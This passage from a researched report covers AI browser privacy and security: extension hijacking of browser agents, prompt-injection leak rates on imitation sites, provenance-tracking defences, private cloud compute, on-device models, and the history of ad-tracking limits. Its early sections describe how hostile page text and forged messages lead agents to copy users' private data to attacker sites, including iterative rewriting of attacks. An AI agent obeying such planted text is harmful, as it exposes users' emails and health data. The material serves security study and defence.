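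The damage depended on what each company had allowed its assistant to do. In Chrome, the extension could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone, but it couldn't control the agent. In Comet, it could read files, see the browsing history and control the agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension, it could control the agent but not read files. Any extension that can alter every page is already dangerous, so BragJack adds the most risk in Chrome and Comet, where the extension could reach beyond web pages to the computer.

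In early January 2026, Google fixed the Chrome flaw, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, rated 4.2, on 2 July. The other three have no public vulnerability number, and the evidence for them is Forever Security's own account. The company says it received a reward of between $600 and $7,000 for each of the five, which suggests the makers took the reports seriously.

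The user must first have installed the malicious extension, but people do install such extensions, as Urban VPN's copying of chats showed. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) reports on 19 malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge. *LayerX Finds Malicious ChatGPT Extensions Hijack User Accounts* (Underhill, 2026) describes others that took over people's ChatGPT sessions. None of these cases used BragJack.

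A hostile website might also send forged commands without an extension's help. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source AI browsers and seven extensions, including Sider and Harpa, and found all nine vulnerable. Each product kept the assistant's main program separate from the web pages it read, but the main program accepted messages from the pages' side without properly checking who had sent them. An attacker could therefore forge a request from the user or retrieve stored data, such as past conversations.

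This attack first requires a serious browser flaw that lets a web page run its own code in the process that displays it. Lee and colleagues counted at least one such flaw in Chrome every two months, on average, from 2023 to 2025. Browser makers patch these flaws, and Site Isolation normally limits the damage to one site, but a vulnerable assistant lets the attacker get past that limit. Ordinary programming can fix the assistant's vulnerability by verifying that a request came from the user, which is much easier than teaching a model to recognise every deception.

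### How often attacks succeed

To measure how often hostile text on one site makes an agent leak private data from another, Wang and colleagues built imitation websites. Ten kinds held private data, including email, banking and pharmacy sites, and five kinds, such as Reddit and Google Forms, let an attacker post or collect text. In each run, the agent first did a task involving private data on one site, then a harmless task on a second site that contained hostile text. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

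Added together, the published results show that Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%). Comet leaked it in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which company's model it used. The rates varied by site, with Atlas leaking data into imitation Google Forms in 29 of 30 runs but into GitHub pages in 12 of 30. The attacker controlled the whole form, and the user had asked the agent to fill it in, so the agent had less reason to stop.

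These rates are high for products that companies had already tried to protect, but they do not mean that two-thirds of Atlas users lost data, because every run contained an attack and the private data was already in the agent's context. When the researchers removed the hostile text, they found no leaks between sites visited one after the other. Data did leak without an attacker when one site was embedded in another and the user asked the agent to write a summary of everything into the outer page. This happened in every run, but they tested only one browser this way.

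Attacks succeed more often when attackers can revise their text. With GPT-5.4 running the open-source browser BrowserOS, handwritten attacks placed on imitation Reddit pages succeeded about 20% of the time, averaged across the ten kinds of private site. When another model repeatedly rewrote and retried the hostile text, the average rose to about 54%. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

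Anthropic has published how often attacks succeed against its own agent. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reported that attacks succeeded nearly a quarter of the time in the company's tests of Claude for Chrome, which launched in August 2025. The rate was 23.6% without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases. In November 2025, the company reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with further safeguards, against an attacker that adapted its methods, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Anthropic has since released newer models.

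That is a large improvement, though the tests weren't identical and Anthropic chose them. Zenity reported its attacks on the same extension in December and January. An attack can work reliably even if the average success rate is 1%, because the average covers many attempts and an attacker needs only one that works.

Even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, repeated attempts can make at least one success likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

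| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts aren't independent. A wording that fails once will often fail again on the same model, so repeating it helps an attacker less than the table implies. But an attacker can test wordings privately on their own copy of the browser and publish only one that works. The people who encounter it then face a much higher risk than the average rate.

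Most people also encounter few attacks. Suppose an agent reads 50 pages a day, one page in 100,000 is hostile, and 1% of hostile pages succeed. One user's chance of an attack succeeding in a year would be about 0.2%, which many people would accept. Among 10 million users, though, there would be about 18,000 successful attacks. (The inputs are invented, and the share of hostile pages is the hardest to guess, because attackers will write more of them if they pay.)

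### Tracking where text came from

Wang and colleagues also built SOPGuard, a defence that restores some of the separation. It labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. If the agent summarises an email, the summary keeps the webmail site's label. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's label with the page's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user.

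In BrowserOS, the check reduced the leak rate on the researchers' own test to zero. The browser took 2% to 6% longer to run, with no statistically significant loss in its ability to complete tasks. Unlike training a model to resist attacks, the check doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, so rewording an attack shouldn't help.

The zero means no data crossed without approval. If the woman asks her agent to find a referral letter and copy its details into the clinic's form, SOPGuard will interrupt a transfer she wants. She then has to notice whether anything else from her mailbox is about to go into the form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings. A rule this strict would produce many warnings, since it treats even "www.example.com" and "example.com" as different origins.

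Labels on text may also miss what an agent reveals through its choices. *AgentTell* (2026) tested six models in 9,760 sessions and found that an agent could leak facts learned on one site to another through its choices there. No page contained an attack or asked for those facts, and the same-origin policy remained intact. Brave's shopping tests found similar leaks through agents' clicks. To prevent these leaks, the browser would have to keep unrelated material out of the model's context, for example by starting each task with an empty context.

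### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

None of these studies found a member of the public who lost data through the attacks they describe. LayerX used a prepared file, Wang and colleagues used invented people, and Forever Security's findings were demonstrations, with no sign of real-world attacks.

Public records can blur the difference between attacks that researchers have demonstrated and attacks that have harmed people. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, describes the spamming of WhatsApp contacts as harm that had already happened, but also calls the attack a proof of concept by researchers. Anyone counting such entries would overestimate how many people AI browsers had harmed.

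Malicious extensions have harmed real people, so for now they are the better-documented danger. No victims of hijacked agents are known, which is somewhat reassuring, especially since millions of people have access to these tools. But this is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for stolen passwords, because a hijacked agent typically works from the victim's own browser and accounts. An email service's records may show only that the user opened some messages and sent one.

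## Whether running the model on the device keeps data private

Keeping websites apart doesn't stop an assistant from sending their text to its operator. If the model runs on the user's device, the text may not need to leave the device. For tasks too hard for a laptop or phone, Apple and Google have built cloud systems where, they say, even their own staff can't see users' data.

### Three ways to summarise a test result

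Suppose the woman in the fertility clinic example opens her hormone results in the clinic's patient portal and asks for a summary in plain English. Whether the model runs on her device or on a server affects where the text goes next, but the clinic, any tracker on the page and any extension that can read the page have the same access either way.

With an on-device model, the browser passes the text to a model stored on the user's disk, and the user's processor produces the summary. If the browser can still summarize text with the internet connection turned off, the model runs locally, but the browser could still send a copy of the text later. To check for that, someone would have to record the browser's traffic, as Vekaria and colleagues did with extensions.

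With an ordinary cloud model, the browser encrypts the text and sends it to the operator. Companies commonly encrypt stored data too, but this protection disappears while a model processes a prompt (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The prompt is then in the server's memory as plain text.

A private cloud is meant to close that gap. Before sending anything, her device requests proof of which software the server is running. The server's hardware returns a signed certificate, called an attestation, and the device checks it against the approved software. The device then sends the encrypted text to an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read. The software there decrypts the text, runs the model, returns the summary, and deletes the text and summary from the server.

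| | On-device model | Ordinary cloud | Private cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the results | Anyone with enough access to her computer, including through malware | The operator, and anyone who breaks into its servers | Nobody else, if the design works |
| Whom she has to trust | The makers of her browser and operating system | The operator and its staff | The makers of the chips and of the approved software |
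| What outsiders can check | Traffic leaving the computer | That the text left, but little afterwards | Attestations, any software the company publishes, and audits |

Outsiders have one indirect way to test an ordinary cloud, which is to plant fake secrets in prompts and watch for anyone who uses them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore did this to AI providers. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, disconnected three of them after the campaign exposed a breach or misuse. But this method only catches people who try to use the planted secrets, so it wouldn't reveal a company that quietly used a hormone result to choose an ad.

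### How private the private clouds are

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for it. Servers must keep nothing after a request, technical limits must enforce the privacy promises, and staff must have no special access to running servers. Attackers must not be able to single out one person's requests, and outside researchers must be able to verify these protections.

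Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), relays run by other companies hide the user's IP address, and an anonymous token replaces the user's identity. Google also claims that nobody else, "including Google", can access the user's data.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, supports a weaker claim. After 100 person-days of work, the consultants concluded that a rogue administrator should not be able to get user data, and that outsiders should not get it "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google could, for instance, authorise a modified server that sends a copy of everything elsewhere.

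The design protects the woman's results from a curious Google engineer, but not from Google itself if the company decided to extract them. The auditors considered this unavoidable, because whoever builds the chips can always add a way to extract data from them. Mathematicians know how to compute on data that stays encrypted, or to split a calculation among several companies so that none has all the data. These methods can handle simple jobs such as producing a digital signature, but a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computing.

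Anderson and colleagues also found that an attacker might be able to identify users by the timing of their requests, though they rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match a request to a person. The audit didn't cover the phone apps that use the system or the AMD platform behind some of the enclaves.

In 2025 Google published only digests of its server programs. A digest is a short fingerprint that can confirm that two copies of a program are identical but can't show what the program does. In September 2026, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* that the company had since published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and that devices would be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

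Apple publishes the programs themselves and gives researchers a way to run them on their own computers. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw that a researcher found this way. An attacker who could supply a server's setup files could take control of the server as it started up, then send its logs, including some from the AI system, to an outside computer. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. The flaw shows that Apple's guarantees could fail, but someone outside the company found it because Apple let people inspect the programs. Outsiders would be far less likely to find a similar flaw in an ordinary cloud.

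Apple's system now depends on more companies, because in June Apple began extending it to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia and Intel chips. For parts that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, Apple requires proof from at least two independent suppliers, so one dishonest supplier shouldn't be able to expose the data alone. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google made the software that hosts the system open source for inspection. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

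Smaller providers have had more security problems. One of the three that OpenRouter disconnected was apparently Phala, which runs only private-cloud servers. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, attackers used software flaws to run their own code between 6 and 8 November. One flaw was an administrator control that required no password. Volunteer reviewers had flagged it in August without realising that it could let someone run code. The hardware worked as intended in that case, but an attestation only confirms which program is running, and that program can still have flaws.

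Google also plans to add memory to Private AI Compute, which has so far erased everything when a task ends. Pogorelec writes that encrypted storage will keep information between sessions and only the user's devices will hold the keys. This could make an assistant much more useful, but someone who broke into an enclave might then get months of context, instead of one request, from each user whose device had just unlocked that storage.

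Most browser users can't yet choose this kind of cloud for their assistant. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes the system's first uses as Pixel phone features, such as suggestions and recording summaries. Google can access chats from Gemini in Chrome, since human reviewers see some of them. OpenAI said in November that it was testing its own private processing, according to Miller.

### What browsers run on the device

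Chrome's on-device model is Gemini Nano, the smallest of Google's Gemini family. It helps detect scam pages and, if the user turns on the feature, may help draft text for web forms. Websites can also use the model. But the Gemini panel and auto browse, which handle most of the tasks people expect of an AI assistant, rely on Google's servers. Firefox similarly translates pages and describes images in PDFs on the device, but its chatbot sidebar opens services such as ChatGPT, which run on their companies' servers.

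Many computers can't run Chrome's model. According to Google's *The Prompt API*, it needs either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of its own memory, or 16 GB of ordinary memory and at least four processor cores. In August, Kerns (2026) reported in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* that Chrome also needs about 20 GB of free disk space before it will download the model, although the model takes up only about 4 GB. People with cheap or old computers therefore have less access to local processing.

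The main drawback of running the model on the device is lower quality. The original Gemini Nano models from 2023 had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Mint Security. Apple's rebuilt Siri uses a server model with 1.2 trillion, according to The Next Web, or about 370 times as many as the larger Nano. Chrome's current model is probably larger than the 2023 versions, because 3.25 billion parameters at the original four bits each would fill only about 1.6 GB.

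Size is a rough guide to quality, and it doesn't show how many more mistakes the small model would make when summarising a web page. Apple's and Google's choices are better evidence. Apple handles simple requests on the device but sends complex reasoning and tasks that require an agent to servers. Google used the cloud to let its Recorder app summarise recordings in more languages. Both companies advertise on-device privacy, so they presumably wouldn't have used servers for these tasks if small models had been good enough.

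A small model may be fine for a short page of test results, but the original Nano could take in only about 24,000 words at a time, so ten long tabs might not fit. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* also warn that models can produce incorrect text that sounds convincing, and cite a translated legal form as a case where this matters. If the local model confuses a normal hormone level with a low one, the woman might reasonably have preferred a better summary, even if it was less private.

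### Websites that use Chrome's model

Chrome also lets websites use its on-device model. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, a risk analysis published in November by the security company TrendAI, found that Chrome installs a 4.27 GB model on suitable desktop computers without asking. Any website with an encrypted (HTTPS) connection can then run the model, and Chrome doesn't ask for consent, show that the model is in use, or limit how often a site can use it. TrendAI sells AI security products, but other sources support much of this.

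The privacy consultant Alexander Hanff complained about the download in May. An Engadget reporter found the file on their own Mac, in a folder that is normally hidden (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). When people deleted the file, Chrome downloaded it again unless they turned off a setting.

Google replied at the time that it had offered the model since 2024, and that it powers scam detection and tools for developers "without sending your data to the cloud". It added that Chrome removes the model when a computer runs low on resources, and that since February it had been introducing a setting to turn the model off permanently. The full statement is in 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026). 9to5Google found the setting on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome. Google didn't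 explain in its reply why Chrome couldn't ask users before installing the model.

Google's documentation and TrendAI's findings are compatible on access by websites. MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, explains that a site can start using the model only if the visitor has recently interacted with the page, for example by clicking a menu. This stops a page from starting the model as soon as it loads, but the visitor hasn't agreed to the model being used and probably won't realise that it has started. Chromium's guidelines call for "obvious indications that model output is being used", though it's not clear whether Google meant this to cover text that websites generate. MDN notes that two browser makers oppose the specification.

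A site that uses the model sends it text and receives its answer, but doesn't get access to the woman's other tabs or her chats with Gemini. The site can also check whether the model is available. *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a developer's blog post, lists four possible replies: unavailable, downloadable, downloading and available. The reply reveals a little about her computer, which could help a tracker recognise it. But four replies can divide visitors into at most four groups, so a tracker would need many other details to identify someone. The speed of the model's answers might also reveal something about her hardware.

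The larger risk is that a site could use the model on a visitor's computer to draw conclusions about her. A shop could give the model everything she has typed or viewed on its pages and ask whether she is likely to be pregnant. It could already do this on its own servers, but it would have to pay for the computing. A tracker on the page could try the same thing. If the tracker sent back only the word "pregnant", a researcher recording the traffic might overlook it, whereas pages of copied text would be obvious. A site could also keep the model running for its own purposes and drain the visitor's battery.

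These uses are hypothetical. Chrome could make most of them harder by asking the user's permission before a site runs the model, as it does for the camera, or at least by showing an icon while the model is running. Too many requests would bring back the problem of people approving everything, but few sites need a language model to display a page.

### What a local agent can still give away

An on-device model processes text without sending it to the operator, but an agent often has to send data to someone else to do its job. If a local agent books a clinic appointment, the clinic still receives the user's name and email address, and any trackers on the sites the agent visits can still log those visits.

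A local model also wouldn't prevent the theft described earlier, in which the agent followed an instruction in a patient review to copy her emails into a comment form. A model can mistake hostile text for an instruction wherever it runs. A local agent might be easier to fool, because its model would be smaller and many laptops would struggle to run a second model to check its actions. Limiting which sites a local agent can use would work as well as it does for a cloud agent.

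A breach at the operator would expose less of the user's data, because the operator would never have received the pages she visited. Anything the agent remembers would be on her computer instead, where malware or a partner who shares the computer might find it.

### Choosing ads on the device

A browser can also keep an advertising profile on the device. Brave has sold ads this way since 2019. Its browser downloads a catalogue of ads that is the same for many people in a region. It sorts the pages a person visits by interest, compares these interests with the catalogue and picks an ad, all on the device. When the person views or clicks the ad, the browser reports this with an anonymous token, so Brave can bill the advertiser without learning who the person is. Google's abandoned Topics system also worked out people's interests in the browser, but it then passed some of them to websites and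 ad companies.

With ads like Brave's, neither the advertiser nor the ad company needs the woman's browsing history. This protects her more than ChatGPT's approach, which requires her to trust OpenAI.

The browser can keep her interests secret only if it also downloads many ads that don't match them. If it asked the server for fertility ads alone, the request would reveal her interest in fertility. For a large ad business, this would mean a large download. If 100,000 advertisers, about as many as ChatGPT had in October, each ran ten ads of one kilobyte, the catalogue would take up about 1 GB without images. (The number of ads per advertiser and their size are invented for illustration.) Brave can use a much smaller catalogue, but with fewer ads to choose from, the best match will often be worse.

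There is little independent evidence on Brave's ads. Anyone can inspect the browser's open-source code and record what it sends, but that can't show what happens on Brave's servers. The high click rates Brave has advertised are a poor guide to how well such ads would do in Chrome, because Brave has rewarded many users with digital tokens for viewing ads, and people who choose Brave tend to care about privacy more than most.

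Even when the model runs on the device, an advertiser can tell which ad a user clicked to reach its site, as it can in ChatGPT. The ads can also reveal private information to people nearby. A colleague who sees a third fertility ad on the user's screen may guess why it is there, even if no company has inferred the reason.

Selecting ads on the device also does not make them less manipulative. A profile stored on a woman's own laptop could record that she is anxious about her age, and the software could then pick the ad most likely to play on that anxiety. The chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment persuaded people using what they had told it minutes earlier, and it could have done so just as well running on their own computers.

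## What earlier browser limits on ad tracking achieved

Google also tried to have the browser work out people's interests, on a much larger scale than Brave, but gave up in 2025. Other browsers had taken the simpler approach of blocking trackers' cookies. Both efforts ran for years, so they have a longer track record than the protections browser makers are now building for AI assistants.

### Blocking third-party cookies

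A cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in the browser and gets back on the next visit. A third-party cookie comes from another company whose material appears on the page. Suppose the woman in the fertility clinic example visits the websites of the clinic, a pharmacy and a newspaper, and all three have a tracker from the same ad company. On the clinic's site, the tracker stores a cookie containing a number, such as 48213. Her browser sends that number back to the ad company when she visits the other two sites, so the company can put all three visits into one profile.

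Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default since 2020. Firefox blocks cookies from known trackers and gives every other third party a separate set of cookies on each site, which is called partitioning. An ad company that isn't on Firefox's list would get one ID number for a visitor on a clinic's site and a different one on a pharmacy's. Brave also blocks many trackers from loading by checking each request against lists of known tracking addresses. A blocked tracker can't record anything, but a new one can work until someone adds it to a list. Partitioning works on unknown trackers too, though the ad company still learns what the visitor does within each site.

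*The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) compared Chrome with Firefox on the 10,000 most popular websites. In Chrome, third parties set ordinary cookies, which work across sites, on about 70% of the sites. Firefox's default settings let them set only partitioned cookies, which are kept separate for each site. The comparison counts cookies, so it can't show how many of these companies still recognised people in Firefox by other means.

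### How trackers got around the limits

One of those means is fingerprinting, in which a script collects details such as the screen size and operating system version. The combination may be rare enough to recognise the browser again. Users have nothing to delete because the script doesn't store any data in the browser.

Shared logins are often more reliable. If the woman gives the pharmacy and the newspaper the same email address, both can send a hash of it to an ad company, which can then link the two accounts. Blocking cookies doesn't prevent this. A browser or phone can help by creating a different address for each site, as Apple's Hide My Email does, but she would have to use that feature every time.

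Trackers can also pose as part of the site. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, explains that a newspaper can create an address such as "metrics.news.com" that leads to a tracker's servers. The browser treats cookies from that address as the newspaper's own. Researchers first documented this trick, called CNAME cloaking, in 2014, and it became common later in the decade as browsers restricted tracking. Brave looks up where such an address leads before deciding whether to block it. *Towards Understanding First-Party Cookie Tracking in the Field* (2022) points out that browsers can't block every address that leads to another company's servers, because websites also use them for ordinary hosting.

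Server-side tracking is the hardest method to block. The newspaper's own server passes the data on, as with OpenAI's Conversions API, and nothing in the browser reveals this. According to *SoK*, researchers have always observed tracking from the browser, so they can't see this kind either, and nobody has a good way to measure how common it is. If studies find fewer trackers in browsers over the next few years, tracking may have declined or may just be better hidden.

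### How Google's Topics worked

Google announced its Privacy Sandbox in 2019, a set of tools meant to let Chrome drop third-party cookies while keeping most of what advertisers used them for. Topics, the tool for personalised ads, replaced an earlier plan that grouped people with similar browsing. Critics had attacked that plan because the sequence of groups someone belonged to over time could identify them.

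Beugin and McDaniel (2024), in *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data*, describe how the version released in early 2024 worked:

1. Each week, Chrome sorted the sites a person had visited into 469 topics. It used a list of about 50,000 sites that Google had labelled, and a small model on the device for the rest.
2. It chose the person's top five topics for that week.
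3. When an ad company on a page asked, Chrome sent it up to three topics, one for each of the past three weeks.
4. For each week, Chrome picked one of the five real topics 95% of the time, and any of the 469 at random the other 5%.

An ad company could receive a real topic only if the person had recently visited a site on that topic where the company was present.

Suppose the woman's top five topics were running, travel, mortgages, cookery and dogs. Each had a 19% chance (95% divided by five) of being the week's topic on a given site, while any other topic had a chance of about 0.01%. The random topics were supposed to let her deny any particular interest, but this was a weak defence because 19 topics out of 20 were real, although the chance that at least one was random rose to 14% with three topics.

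Google left out subjects it considered sensitive, such as religion and politics. An ad company would have learned less from topics like "running" and "dogs" than from a tracker on the clinic's page. But it could still guess at a sensitive fact from a harmless topic, such as a sudden interest in children's clothing.

### Re-identifying people from their topics

Topics was supposed to stop companies from recognising someone on different sites. Chrome therefore made a separate random choice for each site, so a newspaper might get "running" in a week when a pharmacy got "dogs". But both choices came from the same five interests. Given the system's settings, two sites would get the same new topic for the same person in about 18% of weeks. For two people with no interests in common, the topics would match in about 0.02% of weeks. Real people share many popular interests, which makes matching much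 harder than those figures imply, but a site gathers more evidence for a match the longer it keeps records.

A site could also remove most of the random topics by keeping only the topics it had received at least twice. Jha, Leonardi and colleagues (2023) calculated in *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* that a particular random topic would almost never turn up twice by chance within 30 weeks. This filter would also remove some of the person's rarer interests.

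In *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023), Carey, Dick and colleagues at Google simulated Topics on the browsing histories of 10 million people and tried to match users of one site with users of another. The table compares their result with those of the two outside teams.

| Study | People | How long the sites watched | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 1,000 simulated users, modelled on real browsing | Possibly many weeks | Up to 15–17% |
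| Carey and colleagues (Google) | 10 million | 8 overlapping weeks | Under 3% |
| Beugin and McDaniel | 1,207 paid German volunteers | 1, 2 and 3 observations | 2%, 3% and 4% |

Finding one person among 10 million is much harder than finding one among 1,000, so Google's rate is less reassuring than it looks beside the others. A random guess would be right one time in 10 million. Even a 2% success rate would mean 200,000 correct matches if a site tried to identify all 10 million people.

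Google answered this sort of criticism by comparing Topics with the third-party cookies it would replace. Those cookies identify the same browser on every site, so cutting the identification rate from almost 100% to 3% would have been a big improvement. That argument is fair for Chrome users, but not for people using Safari or Firefox, which already blocked those cookies and never adopted Topics.

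The two sides also argued about data. Outside researchers had to work with small samples or invented users, which made their results easy to dismiss as unrealistic. Google had realistic data but kept it private, so nobody else could check its results. Beugin and McDaniel avoided both problems by using browsing histories from 2018 that anyone can download. Each week, at least 93% of the people in this dataset had a combination of top five topics that nobody else in it had, and about half kept three or more of the five from one week to the next. Someone with steady, unusual habits is much easier to recognise than someone whose interests change every week, so an average can hide how exposed some people are.

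Advertisers complained that common topics such as "News" were useless to them. Google responded by favouring topics with more commercial value, which tended to be more specific and so probably made people easier to tell apart. Probably no setting could have avoided this conflict between usefulness to advertisers and privacy, since a topic helps an advertiser only if it distinguishes some people from others.

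### Why Google kept third-party cookies

Google originally planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within about two years. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared this would harm competition, because rival ad companies depended on those cookies while Google would still have data from its own services. In February 2022, the CMA accepted binding promises from Google not to favour its own ad business and to let regulators take part in the design.

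CMA (2025), the regulator's final decision on the case, describes how Google abandoned the plan. In July 2024, Google decided to keep the cookies and ask every Chrome user whether to restrict them. In April 2025, it decided not to ask users either. On 17 October 2025, it retired Topics and most of the other tools, and the CMA released it from its promises the same day. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation had objected to the release, partly because they feared Google might change its mind again. The CMA replied that its concerns had depended on Google removing the cookies, which Google no longer planned to do.

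AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month* reported that the UK's privacy regulator had been unhappy that Google was keeping third-party cookies. A change that protects users from other companies can also protect Google from competitors, so it isn't surprising that the privacy and competition regulators saw it differently.

Google attributed its decision to retire the tools to low adoption and feedback about how useful they were likely to be (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). Xiao (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, reported that Topics was used on about 13% of page loads in Chrome, mostly because of a few ad companies' scripts. Grib and colleagues found that 265 organisations had registered to use the restricted tools, but only 41 of them were still using any Sandbox tool in January 2026. By then even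 Google's ad platform, DoubleClick, had dropped every Sandbox tool except partitioned cookies.

This doesn't prove that private ads can't work. Ad companies had little reason to rebuild their systems around Topics while the old cookies still worked in Chrome, and even less once Google said the cookies would stay. Removing the cookies for everyone would have forced companies to adapt and settled the question, but Chrome never did it.

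### What tracking is worth

In a smaller test in early 2024, Google turned off third-party cookies in about 1% of Chrome browsers, and in a quarter of those it also turned off the Sandbox tools. Google and more than 20 other organisations compared how ads performed with and without the cookies. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) brings the results together.

Publishers, the sites that show ads, earned around 30% less per ad shown without the cookies, even with the new tools. Criteo's *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements* says Google had aimed for a loss of no more than 5%. Criteo makes much of its money from ads that depend on cookies, but Google's own figures also showed a loss above 5%.

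| Change without third-party cookies | Google's test | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher revenue per ad shown | −27% (Ad Manager), −15% (AdSense) | Around −30% in the CMA's overall summary |
| Advertisers' spending | −14% (Display & Video 360), −11% (Google Ads) | −42%, −60% and −67% |
| Share of ads that people clicked | +4% (Display & Video 360) | −12%, −24%, −30% and −67% |

Much of the disagreement about spending and clicks probably comes from what each company tested. Many of the outside results concern Protected Audience, the Sandbox tool for retargeting, or showing people ads for things they have already looked at elsewhere. If someone viewed a tent in an online shop, Chrome would remember it and later run an auction on their computer to decide whether to show an ad for it. Retargeting relies on cookies more than other advertising does, and in Google's test, spending on it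 through Display & Video 360 also fell by about half. Google's headline figures left out ads that its new system couldn't handle yet, which made the tools look better.

Protected Audience recovered some of the lost value but slowed ads down. Three companies reported that the delay grew by 19%, 115% to 152%, and about 200%. Topics made almost no difference to results, so if Google had gone ahead with it, people would have revealed a few interests every week for very little benefit to anyone.

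The 30% figure may also overstate what publishers would lose if every browser blocked these cookies. Only 1% of browsers were affected, so advertisers could move their money to the other 99%. If these cookies disappeared everywhere, advertisers would still want to reach people, so some of that money would presumably come back. The CMA also expected the tools to work better once more companies used them.

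Advertisers seem to have had less to lose than publishers. Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu estimated that retargeted ads on ordinary websites brought in 4.4% of advertisers' sales and other intended results. According to the CMA, their figures implied that advertisers would lose about 3.6% of their total sales and other results if Protected Audience replaced cookies, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. A shop has many other ways to find customers, while a newspaper may depend on ad income, so advertisers could lose little even if publishers lost a lot.

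None of these figures measures what personalised ads are worth to the people who see them. Clicks are a rough clue, but someone can click on an ad and regret the purchase. Users may also lose if a free site can no longer pay its writers, as publishers usually argue, but the tests were too short to show whether that would happen.

### Measuring ads without following people

Google hasn't replaced Topics, and Chrome still accepts third-party cookies by default. Google kept partitioned cookies and a few other tools, none of which is for choosing ads. The main work now under way aims only to tell advertisers whether their ads led to sales, without telling them who bought what. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft standard with editors from Google, Mozilla and Meta, describes how browsers could do this.

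Suppose a tent maker advertises on a newspaper's site and a hiking forum. When a reader sees the ad on the newspaper's site, the browser records where it appeared. If the reader later buys a tent, the tent maker requests a report from the browser, which returns an encrypted list of counts, with a one for the newspaper and a zero for the forum. For a buyer who never saw the ad, the browser returns a list of zeros. The tent maker can't tell the two lists apart because it can't decrypt them.

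The shop collects thousands of these reports and sends them to an outside service that the browser maker has approved. The service adds them up, changes each total by a small random amount and sends back the results. For example, it might report 412 sales for the newspaper when the true number was 405, and 187 for the forum when the true number was 190. The random amount is large enough to hide whether any one person is in the total. This technique is called differential privacy. A shop could cancel out the randomness by requesting the same totals many times, so each browser limits how much it contributes to any one site's totals.

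The draft acknowledges that the system covers only one browser, so it would miss a sale if someone saw an ad in the ChatGPT phone app and bought the tent on a laptop. It also acknowledges that the system's counts include people who would have bought a tent anyway, and that any benefit to users is indirect, because they would be helping advertisers spend money more efficiently in the hope that this pays for better free websites.

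Some people in the industry think the design of the W3C's Attribution API favours large companies. Don Marti, a consultant, argues in Digiday's *Fears of Big Tech bias underpin debates around W3C's Attribution API* that it would give too much credit to search, social media and app-store ads, at the expense of sites such as newspapers. James Rosewell of the Movement for an Open Web, a pressure group, objects that it would give browsers too much control over measurement, according to Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement*. Aram Zucker-Scharff of The Washington Post, who co-chairs the group writing the standard, replies that the work began before the Privacy Sandbox and is done in public.

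Chrome's developers said in December 2025 that they would build a prototype, which *Intent to Prototype* (Chromestatus, 2025) calls a multi-browser effort. The developers of Firefox and Safari have worked on earlier versions of the idea. But the draft could still change, and it will face the same difficulty as the Sandbox as long as Chrome lets advertisers measure sales with cookies instead.

### What carries over to AI assistants

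Earlier browser limits still work against older kinds of tracker, including OpenAI's code on shops' websites. Brave can block that code once its address is on a blocklist, and partitioning can stop a cookie from linking visits to different shops. Neither helps if the link in a ChatGPT ad contains its own identifier, because clicking the link sends the identifier to the shop. The browser would have to recognise the identifier and remove it from the link, as Brave does with some known tracking identifiers.

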